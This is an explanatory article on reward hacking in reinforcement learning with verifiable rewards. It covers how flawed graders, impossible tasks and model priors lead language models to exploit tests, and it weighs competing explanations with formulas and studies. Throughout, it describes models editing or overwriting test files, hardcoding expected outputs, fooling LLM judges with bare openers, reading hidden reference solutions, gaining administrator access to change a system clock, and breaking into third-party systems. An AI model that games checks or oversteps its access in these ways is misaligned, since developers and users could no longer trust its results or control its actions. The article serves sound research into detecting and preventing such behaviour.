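# Flaws in reinforcement learning environments and graders as a cause of reward hacking

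## How graders reward language models, and how they reward the wrong thing

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score in training without doing the task its designers intended. Language models do this most visibly in programming, where a model may delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, or write code that works only on the inputs the tests use. The problem grew as AI companies began, in about 2025, to train their models heavily on tasks that a program can score without human help. These scoring programs have flaws that models can exploit. It is disputed whether the flaws cause reward hacking or only allow an existing tendency to show.

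### From text prediction to trial and error

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gradually gets better at predicting each next fragment of text in an enormous body of text and code. The pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Given a programming problem, it assigns some probability to a correct program, some to various incorrect ones, and a little, perhaps very little, to a program that rigs its own test.

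Later training stages shift those probabilities. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), the usual order is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which became a major stage in 2025. In RLVR, a program scores the model's output. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, describes the simplest version, in which a function checks the answer and returns a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. The model that enters a round of reinforcement learning is the base model for that round, and its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different behaviors, including exploits.

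In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm updates the model's weights so that successful attempts become more likely. The grader can be a test suite, a script, a reference answer or another language model. The environment consists of the task and everything the model can see and act on, including the grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI and found that they used the term "environment" differently. Some sold environments containing hundreds of tasks, while others counted each task as a separate environment.

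Take a small example. The prompt asks for a Python function `is_leap(year)` that returns `True` for leap years and `False` for all others. A year is a leap year if 4 divides it, except that a century year also has to be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The grader runs three tests and pays a reward of 1 if all of them pass, otherwise 0:

```
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
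assert is_leap(1996) == True
```

Three tests is a realistic number. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems that researchers often use for training, averages 3.1 tests per task, according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026).

In one turn of the loop, the model writes, say, eight different programs for this prompt, and the grader runs the tests on each. In GRPO, a common method, the update then makes the programs that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so, and training moves on to the next task. The update depends only on the scores, not on what the author of the task meant by "leap year". Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts. If all eight programs get the same score, none is above the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

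### Three flaws in one small task

The three tests above are too weak, because the program `return year % 4 == 0` passes them all but returns the wrong answer for 1900. If one of the eight attempts is correct, five use this shortcut and two crash, the update makes six programs more probable, five of them wrong. A wrong solution that the grader accepts is called a false positive, and the flaw that lets it through is called an opening.

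A model that can read the tests can pass more crudely with `return year in (2024, 1996)`, which contains no leap-year rule. Hardening the environment, which means changing it to close a known loophole, can catch an honest-looking mistake without catching a deliberate cheat. If the task's author adds the test `assert is_leap(1900) == False`, the division-by-4 program fails, but the two-item list still passes because it returns `False` for every year except 2024 and 1996.

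A different flaw makes a task impossible to pass without a hack. Suppose the author mistypes the second test, so that it expects `is_leap(2023)` to be `True`. Every correct program now fails. If the model writes only honest programs, all eight score 0 and the task only wastes computing time. But if one attempt contains the line `if year == 2023: return True` and gets the other two years right, it is the only program to score above the group's average, so the update reinforces it alone.

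Some coding tasks have tests that a correct solution cannot pass. This can happen by accident. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describe tasks from GitHub whose tests required typographical errors in the output. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built such tasks deliberately to measure cheating. They changed one expected value in a working test suite, or added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Contradictory tests are harder to cheat. If one test requires `is_leap(2024)` to be `True` and the next requires it to be `False`, a program has to do something like count the grader's calls and change its answer on the second.

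Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to pass a new task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a pass rate of zero may mean that the task is infeasible. But an impossible task that the model occasionally cheats its way through also has a low but positive pass rate, so this filter can't distinguish it from a hard task that the model occasionally solves. One founder mentioned a check that can, which is to have a person solve the task without seeing the answer.

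Finally, the model may be able to manipulate the grader, or the grader may respond to the wrong features of an answer. If the test file sits in the folder where the model works, the model can replace the three lines with `assert True`. It can also leave the file alone and return an object that Python will treat as equal to anything. Where no tests fit the task, developers often use another language model as a judge, which may accept an answer for its form alone. Zhao, Liu and colleagues report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that they discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and produced only short openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge marked as correct even though it had the reference answer. In the training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its actions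 with strings of increasingly complex code until the judge model accepted them.

Graders also reject good work, for instance when a string comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based graders for mathematics mostly make this kind of error. Such errors slow learning, but they reward a hack only when the grader rejects every correct answer, which makes the task impossible.

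### Exploits and accidents

Reward hacking here means earning reward from the grader without doing the intended task. The division-by-4 program and the edited test file both fit this definition, but they are very different behaviors. In an active exploit, the model tampers with the grader or uses knowledge of its checks, as when it edits the test file or hardcodes the years 2024 and 1996. The division-by-4 program is an accidental pass, a wrong solution that looks like an honest attempt and happens to pass the grader's checks.

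Researchers disagree about which of these should be called reward hacking. The Qwen Team treats false positives from thin test coverage as passive and reserves the term for cases where the agent actively exploits something. Zhang studies only the passive kind. The US standards agency NIST, writing in November 2025 about tests of finished models, counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. That rule is sensible for deciding whether a test score is meaningful, but poor for deciding what the model has learned. A model that learns the division-by-4 rule becomes slightly worse at calendars, while one that learns to edit tests can use that method on any task with an editable test file. So a finding that weak tests do little damage in training is not evidence that graders open to tampering are harmless,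 and a dramatic result about tampering may not apply to weak tests.

It is not always possible to tell from the final program whether a model has hacked its reward. A model might know the century rule and leave it out because no test checks it, and the code would be identical to an honest mistake. Correct code can also be the result of reward hacking. The Qwen Team describe agents that look up the original fix for a bug on the internet and submit it, without doing the debugging that the task was meant to teach. To classify either case, a reviewer needs the record of how the model produced the code.

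Much of the evidence comes from test runs in which no training takes place. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, acknowledges in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that "reward hacking" is a loose term for cheating in these runs, because the models receive no reward for their scores. METR treats such cheating as evidence of what earlier training rewarded, but the other side of the dispute can question that inference.

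### What a hack rate divides by

A hack rate is the share of runs in which a model hacks, but published figures use different denominators. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A model makes 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the grader rewards 400 of the 1,000 attempts. Five of the tasks have an editable test file, and the model tries to edit the tests in 40 of its 50 attempts at those tasks, succeeding in 32. On other tasks, 60 attempts pass by accident because the tests are weak.

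| Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 attempts with an active exploit | 1,000 attempts | 4% |
| 5 tasks with at least one active exploit | 100 tasks | 5% |
| 32 successful active exploits | 400 rewarded attempts | 8% |
| 92 false positives of both kinds | 400 rewarded attempts | 23% |
| 40 attempts with an active exploit | 50 attempts on tasks with an editable test file | 80% |

All five rates describe the same model on the same day. If we added 900 tasks with locked test files, on which the model never tries to hack, the overall rate would fall from 4% to 0.4%, while the 80% rate would stay the same. Someone who saw only the overall rate might conclude that the model had improved, when only the mix of tasks had changed. The last row comes closest to measuring the model's tendency to hack, meaning how likely it is to use an opening when there is one.

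Measured rates vary just as widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the Qwen Team used a monitor to detect shortcuts by one of their models, and it flagged 51% of all runs. Flagged runs that succeeded made up 41% of all runs and unflagged successes another 36%, so hacks accounted for about 53% of the successes. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of the runs of OpenAI's model o3 across one suite of software tasks, and in every run on one task from another suite. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a model that had practiced milder forms of cheating altered its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. Every trial offered the chance to do so, so this rate should be compared with the 80% in the bottom row of the table.

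The share of tasks found to be hackable also depends on who searches for exploits. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models try to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, and compared each patch with the gold patch, the reference fix. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. Rajan also examined 873 solutions from the training data of a published coding agent, all of which had passed their tests, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. This figure is hard to compare with the other two because the tasks differ and the agent's data came from attempts to fix bugs, not to find exploits. It also includes both exploits and accidental errors. One of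 the wrong patches special-cases the exact path that the test checks, and another loads only 400 of the 589 components it should.

### The question in dispute

Before language models, researchers called this behavior specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over. They attributed the behavior to misspecified tasks rather than to the learning algorithm.

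That verdict is hard to dispute for a system that starts from nothing. But a language model already has a prior when this training begins, and it can often describe what its users want. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacks fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. The environment that rewards the hack and the model's existing disposition to try it are therefore both possible causes.

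Some evidence suggests that both the environment and the model affect how much reward hacking occurs. In the *Gaia2* experiments, adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped the trick with the code strings. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect this was because they used Qwen 3 models, since GPT-OSS models generalized hacking from one problem to others much more readily in separate fine-tuning experiments.

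An obvious way to test whether hacking depends on flaws in the environments is to repair them and see whether the hacking stops. If it does, that could mean that incentives matter more than priors, or only that a model can't edit a locked test file.

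## The view that flawed environments cause hacking

On this view, models learn to hack because flawed environments reward it. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more probable, whatever the task's author meant to reward, so a grader that accepts wrong work trains the model to produce it. The argument is that training environments contain many exploitable flaws, capable models find them, reward turns a chance discovery into a habit, and fixing a flaw removes the reward for exploiting it.

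Many of the people who argue this way build environments or train models in them. Barber and Denain's interviewees said robustness to hacking was the most important mark of quality, and one of them said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, draws on experience with Google's Gemini models to describe what a coding agent learns if its reward depends only on passing tests: "Read the tests, hardcode the outputs, skip understanding the bug." Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls environments that allow cheating, or that can't be solved without it, "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior." In April 2026 the company froze its production environments for about a month to find and fix such flaws.

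### Why models find the openings

Researchers can leave exploitable flaws in an environment without being unusually careless. *Steering RL Training* describes a plausible mistake in which a researcher defines the tests in setup code that runs before the model's program. The program can then replace the function meant to test it.

Large training runs also need more environments than people can check. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations made it hard for OpenAI to ensure that every training problem had an honest solution, according to its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for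 Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 public tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as attackers, and found exploits in 22% of them.

With enough attempts, a model will find even a rare exploit. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training run in which each step covered 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Suppose that a tenth of those prompts had an exploitable flaw and that the model exploited it in one of every thousand attempts at those prompts. The model would receive two or three false rewards per step, and about 250 in 100 steps, even if training never made the exploit more likely.

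Hard tasks also teach models the skills needed to find flaws in an environment. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, reinforcement learning can teach a model to persist, look for creative solutions, try long shots when nothing better is available, and perhaps think about how the grader will evaluate it. These skills also help with honest work, but they make partial fixes to the environment less effective. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that when the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

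### How reward makes a hack habitual

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze training on scores alone when the grader accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let c be the probability that the model answers correctly, and h the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the grader accepts. The expected reward is c + h. A model with 40% correct answers and 10% false positives gets an average of 0.5 per attempt, the same as a model with 10% correct answers and 40% false positives, so the reward does not favor the first model over the second.

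Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't show which accepted answers are wrong, even if it includes every prompt, response, reward and gradient, because it would look the same if they were all correct. To find the errors, someone has to check answers against information the grader lacks. This supports the case for auditing environments, since a training run with a bad grader won't correct itself.

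GRPO reinforces successes most strongly when they are rare. In the basic formula that Xiaomi used, the strength of the reinforcement is an attempt's reward minus the group's average. If 8 of 16 attempts pass, each pass gets 0.5. If the only pass is a hack, it gets 15/16, or about 0.94, and the 15 honest attempts that failed each become slightly less probable.

OpenAI found hacks that earned rewards in its own training runs. It had asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the hidden original and submitted a copy. The copy earned a reward, and training reinforced the behavior.

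Models can also carry habits beyond the tasks that rewarded them. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. It had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

### What closing an opening does

Once an environment's author fixes a flaw, the exploit that relied on it scores 0. If an honest attempt at the same task passes, the failed hack scores below the group's average and training makes it less probable. Hardening can therefore train the model to stop trying the exploit, as well as removing the reward for it. Zeng and colleagues expect hardened graders to reduce "opportunities for policies to benefit from reward hacking", but they leave testing this in training to future work.

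A lab can get much the same effect without repairing the grader if it can recognize hacks in the records of the attempts. For many of its coding tasks, Xiaomi had a model compare the attempts in each group, and it set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero before calculating the average. This depends on the model's ability to spot the hacks. Its judgments provide the kind of outside information that is needed according to Moya and colleagues' result.

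This correction is incomplete, because a model gets no feedback on a hack it never tries. And on an impossible task with no flaws left to exploit, every attempt scores 0, so the update discourages neither honest failures nor attempts to cheat. One remedy is to reward the model for giving up on such tasks. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* gives the example of a request to fix a bug in a repository that doesn't exist, where the model earns its reward by replying that it can't find the repository.

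### What the view predicts

If flaws cause hacking, models should hack more on tasks that are easier to exploit. The incentive argument claims that training on such tasks makes a model more inclined to try hacking. Researchers testing this have to count attempts as well as successes, because successful hacks will be rarer on tasks with fewer flaws even if models try just as often.

Hardening environments should also reduce hacking. Fixing a flaw in an evaluation immediately stops exploits of it from succeeding, without any change to the model's weights. Fixing the flaw in training should also gradually reduce attempts to exploit it, because failed hacks earn less reward than honest solutions.

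If a flaw that models can exploit stays in the training mix, hacking should become more frequent as training goes on. Anthropic used this reasoning when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real third-party systems. It had found that the models tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet. This biased reasoning appeared in training records but didn't become more common over training, which Anthropic took as a sign that its environments didn't directly reward it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since rewards might keep an already common behavior common.

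The view also predicts more hacking when honest success is impossible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites work that explains the choice between an honest strategy and an exploit by their relative complexity and the agent's ability to search. On an impossible task, only an exploit can earn the reward. OpenAI describes an agent that had to make a social media post show a particular update time, using an interface with no way to set the time. The agent gained administrator access to the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Because impossible tasks can lead to hacking, Anthropic asks outside evaluators to confirm that a challenge has a solution before they give it to a model.

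Finally, if this view is right, a model trained only on sound graders should hack little, even when it later has the chance. This is the view's riskiest prediction, because sound but difficult tasks might teach a model to persist and try long shots, and those traits might be enough to make it hack. The best comparison would train two copies of one model, one on sound graders and the other on flawed ones, and then give both the same opportunities to hack.

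### A weak version and a strong one

The view that flawed environments cause hacking has a weak and a strong version, which are easy to confuse. The weak version is that a model can be rewarded for a hack only if a flaw in the environment allows it. The strong version is that these flaws, rather than the model's prior, determine how often models hack.

The weak version is close to true by definition. A rewarded hack in an environment without a flaw would refute it, but reviewers can never find one if they treat every successful hack as proof of a flaw they had missed. To test the claim, they have to decide before the run what counts as a flaw and what counts as doing the task. That can be difficult because developers sometimes want an agent to find hidden shortcuts, as OpenAI points out. The weak version also doesn't cover attempts, so it could hold even if a model tried to cheat on every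 task and failed on the sound ones.

The strong version is much easier to refute. It implies that models with different priors should reach similar hack rates if they train long enough in the same flawed environments. It would be false if a large gap remained even though both models could find the flaws, or if a model trained on sound graders exploited flaws as often as its copy trained on flawed graders.

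Few of the view's supporters go that far. Auriel W comes closest, telling developers whose environments fail in more than 5% of runs that "you don't have a model problem, you have a harness problem", meaning a problem in the software that the model trains in. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment. Xiaomi also trained its models on examples of corrected hacks before reinforcement learning began, which would be unnecessary if only the environments mattered. Prime Intellect, which runs a hub for training environments, calls the idea that hacking is a problem of badly specified rewards "partially true" in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* and argues that training dynamics matter as well.

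Moya and colleagues' mathematics gives a reason to doubt the strong version. They derive the condition under which false positives grow as a share of accepted answers, using an idealized form of training with continuous updates and no sampling noise. Let C, H and N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, false positives and rejected answers, meaning the changes in the model's weights that raise each one fastest. Let q be the current share of false positives among accepted answers, h / (c + h). The share grows when

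(H − C) · (C − N) + q |H − C|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with q, so it favors false positives more strongly the more common they already are. The first term depends on what else the model learns when it learns to prefer correct answers to rejected ones. It is positive if this learning also favors false positives over correct answers, and negative if it favors correct answers, in which case it can outweigh the second term.

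In the simplest case, a model has one prompt and three possible responses, one of each kind, and training can adjust the score behind each response separately. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the share of false positives grows only if q is above one half. A model that starts with 30% correct answers and 10% false positives will drift toward correct answers, but with those percentages swapped, it will drift toward false positives under the same flawed grader. The threshold would be different in a real language model, where all responses share the same weights, but the example shows how a model's prior can determine which of two equally rewarded behaviors training favors.

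Impossible tasks give defenders of the strong version their best reply. On these tasks c is zero, so every accepted answer is a false positive and q is 1 from the start. In the idealized model, any prior that gives the hack some probability leads to the same result, and a lower starting probability only delays it. In actual training, a model has to try the hack before it can be rewarded for it, and it may never try if its prior makes the hack rare enough.

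## The view that training selects what the pretrained model already does

Training can reward only the hacks that a model tries, and at the start of training the base model's prior determines which hacks it tries and how often it tries them instead of working honestly. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning raises the probability of hacks that a flawed grader accepts, but doesn't teach the model to hack. The base model can already write careless solutions, hardcode answers and edit tests, because it learned from an enormous body of human code and text and perhaps from earlier rounds of training.

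To Zhang, the wrong programs that weak tests rewarded in one set of training runs looked like "pre-existing error modes", because base models had produced the same wrong outputs before any training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, contrast this account, in which a model inherits its hacks, with one in which reinforcement learning amplifies them. The case for inheritance depends largely on one formula.

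### Why equally rewarded answers keep their odds

Suppose a model answers one prompt 1,000 times and gives 400 correct answers, 50 wrong answers that the grader accepts, and 550 wrong answers that it rejects. If we throw away the rejected answers, 450 remain, and the correct ones still outnumber the false positives by 8 to 1. The grader accepts both kinds, so filtering by its verdict doesn't change their ratio.

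Under certain assumptions, reinforcement learning has the same effect. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which helps to keep the output fluent and varied. For a prompt x, training then looks for the policy π, meaning the probabilities that the model gives to its possible responses, that maximizes

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Both sums run over every possible response y. π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model answers x with y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the base, or reference, model. The reward r(x,y) is 1 if the grader accepts y and 0 if it doesn't, so the first sum is the expected reward. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model and is zero if the two are identical. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

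To find the best policy, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. Adding probability to y changes the total at the rate

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β

At the best policy this rate is the same for every response. Otherwise we could raise the total by moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a higher rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

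π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The asterisk marks the best policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a belief update in which π_ref is the prior and exp(r(x,y)/β) is the evidence from the reward.

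Two responses to x with the same reward have the same exponential factor and the same Z(x). Both cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

π\*(y₁|x) / π\*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)

A correct program and a successful hack both earn 1, so training to the optimum leaves the odds between them unchanged. It multiplies the odds of each relative to a rejected answer by exp(1/β). Li and colleagues note that the odds between correct programs and successful hacks also stay the same at every step of any update that multiplies each response's probability by a factor depending only on its reward.

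### A worked example

Take the model from the 1,000 attempts above, with 40% correct answers, 5% wrong but accepted and 55% rejected. The formula gives these results as the penalty gets weaker:

| Penalty β | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.3% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 0.2 | 88.2% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Approaching 0 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% |

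The odds that an accepted answer is correct are 8 to 1 in every row, so one accepted answer in nine is wrong both before and after training. False positives per attempt rise from 5% to 11.1% because more answers are accepted, though someone who looks only at that rate may well conclude that training taught the model to produce them.

Even a very weak penalty matters here. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that reward alone can't distinguish between policies whose answers the grader always accepts. Among these, the penalty favors what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with the rejected answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. In the example, the filtered model's KL divergence from the base model is 0.80, compared with at least 0.92 for a model that gives only correct answers and at least 3.00 for one that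 only hacks. The penalty therefore stops the hacks from taking over but also preserves them, because removing them would increase the KL divergence without increasing the reward.

Training can make hacks inherited from the base model much more common. Suppose that a task is impossible to pass honestly and that the base model edits the tests in 0.09% of attempts and hardcodes the expected outputs in 0.01%. With strong reward, the formula gives 90% test editing and 10% hardcoding. The ratio between the two hacks is still 9 to 1, but hacking has risen from one attempt in a thousand to every attempt. On a task like this, the environment explains why hacking became so common, and the base model's prior explains why most of it is test editing.

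### The link to sharpening

The selection view of hacking applies a broader claim about RLVR, that it sharpens abilities a model already has and adds few new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known defense of that broader claim. It compares models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution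 for 24 of them.

Others have since reached similar conclusions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training Qwen3-14B, reports that training brought a gain of 2.1 percentage points with one attempt per problem, but that the base model solved more problems than the trained model with 64 attempts. It concludes that "RL sharpens. It does not expand", though 30 problems are weak evidence for such a general claim. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Li and colleagues also count Dymetman's work among the studies that support sharpening.

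The crossing curves fit the selection view only loosely, though. A pure filter makes an accepted answer more likely on every training task, so it can't reduce the number of those tasks the model can solve. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) attribute the lost variety to ordinary reinforcement learning, which concentrates on some high-probability answers and neglects others. They designed a training method that targets the filtered distribution directly.

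Other researchers dispute the broader claim. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly present by the end. It also finds many features that training only strengthened. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a sampling method that sharpens a base model, without training it, by favoring its likelier answers. The method did not consistently match the gains from reinforcement learning on competition mathematics.

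The selection view of hacking could be true even if reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because many hacks don't require any. Replacing a test with `assert True` is easier than almost any bug fix. Long exploits are harder to explain this way. If a hack takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole chain once in ten billion attempts. If training on other tasks raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the chain in about 35% of attempts. The base model could already do each step, but it would not have produced the full exploit in any practical number of samples.

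*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, or well-ordered series of tasks, can help a model learn to solve problems it initially fails on every attempt. A set of flawed environments might form such a curriculum by accident, if easy hacks on some tasks prepare the model for harder hacks on others.

### What the formula assumes

The formula requires the base model to have full support, meaning that it gives every response a probability above zero. Language models usually meet this condition, but the probability can be extremely small. Under the formula, a hack with a base probability of 10⁻³⁰ on an impossible task would make up half of all attempts once β falls to about 0.014, but a training run with a billion attempts would almost certainly never produce it.

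The problem in that case is a second assumption, that training reaches the exact optimum. Actual training improves a model in small steps from a limited number of samples. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that GRPO and similar methods only approximate the penalized objective, and some developers drop the penalty altogether, as Zhang did. Dropping it may not matter much, since according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. But Li and colleagues show that without a penalty, plain gradient updates favor whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more common, whereas the filter would not change the odds between them.

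The formula also treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a reward on one task changes its behavior on others. Li and colleagues show that this can move a hack's share above or below the inherited level.

Finally, the odds between two answers stay fixed only if both earn the same reward. Prime Intellect trained a small model on writing tasks with a hidden bonus for using a particular word, so answers with the word had an advantage from the start. The base model used "forgotten" in 7.81% of its stories, and that share reached half after 11 training steps. "Tuesday" went from 0.16% to 47.7% in 100 steps and was still rising. When a hack earns more than honest work, its share grows even if it starts out rare, though it takes longer to spread.

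### Predictions about which hacks appear

If training selects existing behaviors, a trained model's hacks should already appear in samples from its base model. But an auditor needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a hack that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, and a large training run can generate more than that in a single step. A hack's absence from a few dozen base-model samples is weak evidence that training created it.

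The view also predicts that hacks will make up a roughly constant share of rewarded answers. Researchers have to measure this share separately for each task, because the pooled share can rise even under a perfect filter. Suppose a model solves an easy task in 80% of attempts and never hacks it, while on a hard task 5% of its answers are correct and 5% are false positives. If it attempts both equally often, false positives are 5.6% of all accepted answers. With strong reward, the grader accepts every attempt at both tasks. Half of the accepted answers to the hard task are still false positives, but the pooled share rises to 25%. Li and colleagues calculate that filtering alone raises the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in their test environment.

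One apparent counterexample may be compatible with this view. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on programming problems where passing the example tests in the prompt earned full reward. Among programs that passed only those tests, ordinary wrong solutions were fairly common and hardcoded ones much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate. Selection alone can't make the rarer of two equally rewarded behaviors the more common one on a single task. It could do so across all tasks combined if only hardcoded programs passed the grader on many of the harder ones.

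Models with different priors should also end up with different hacks, or different amounts of hacking, in the same environment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes two models with different character training, both of which rarely hacked. After the same reinforcement learning on hackable tasks, one hacked on 52% of a set of impossible coding problems and the other on 13%. The gap supports the claim that the starting model matters, but it would have been hard to predict from the low hack rates beforehand. Changing the prior on purpose provides more direct evidence. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers seeded hacks before reinforcement learning, and these grew into severe hacking during it, even in otherwise weak models.

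A model's initial tendency to hack does not fully determine how quickly hacking takes over. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs and noted when hacks first made up half of a model's attempts. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. Ordering the same pool of problems to delay hacking also nearly doubled how long training went on before hacks reached half of all attempts.

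## The view that a flaw matters only once the model finds it

A third view centers on exploration, meaning the range of things a model tries during training. The base model's prior influences which exploits it tries, and the environment's flaws determine which of those are rewarded. A flaw therefore has no effect on training if no attempt exploits it, and a model inclined to cheat gets no reward for cheating if the grader rejects every cheat.

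Prime Intellect calls hacking a "dynamics problem" and gives three conditions for it. The base model must give the hack some probability, the hack's reward must vary between attempts in the same batch, and honest work must not already provide a stronger training signal. If this is right, telling a model about an exploit should have much the same effect as letting it search for longer, and the same flaw should do more damage on tasks that the model can't solve honestly.

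### The chance of finding an exploit

Suppose that each attempt at a flawed task has the same small probability p of containing an exploit that works. The chance that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Several of the experiments below made 256 attempts per step for 200 steps, or 51,200 attempts in all. In a run of that size, small differences in the prior matter a great deal:

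| Probability per attempt | Expected number of finds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% |

The size of the run matters just as much. Xiaomi's run made about 25,000 attempts per step. At that scale, 200 steps would have a 99% chance of turning up the one-in-a-million exploit if every task had the flaw, and a 39% chance if a tenth of them did. So if no exploit appears in a small run, that is weak evidence that none will appear in a large run in the same environment.

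Finding an exploit once is seldom enough for a model to learn to repeat it, so a better measure of whether a flaw matters is how often training rewards the exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call this the exploit's exposure. They calculate it by multiplying the number of attempts per step by the share in which the starting model produces the exploit and the share of those that the grader accepts. They studied language models that judge answers to mathematics problems and sometimes accept a lone "{" as correct. If the starting model writes "{" in 4% of 256 attempts per step and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, the exposure is 6.5 rewarded attempts per step, compared with 1.3 if the judge accepts it 13% of the time.

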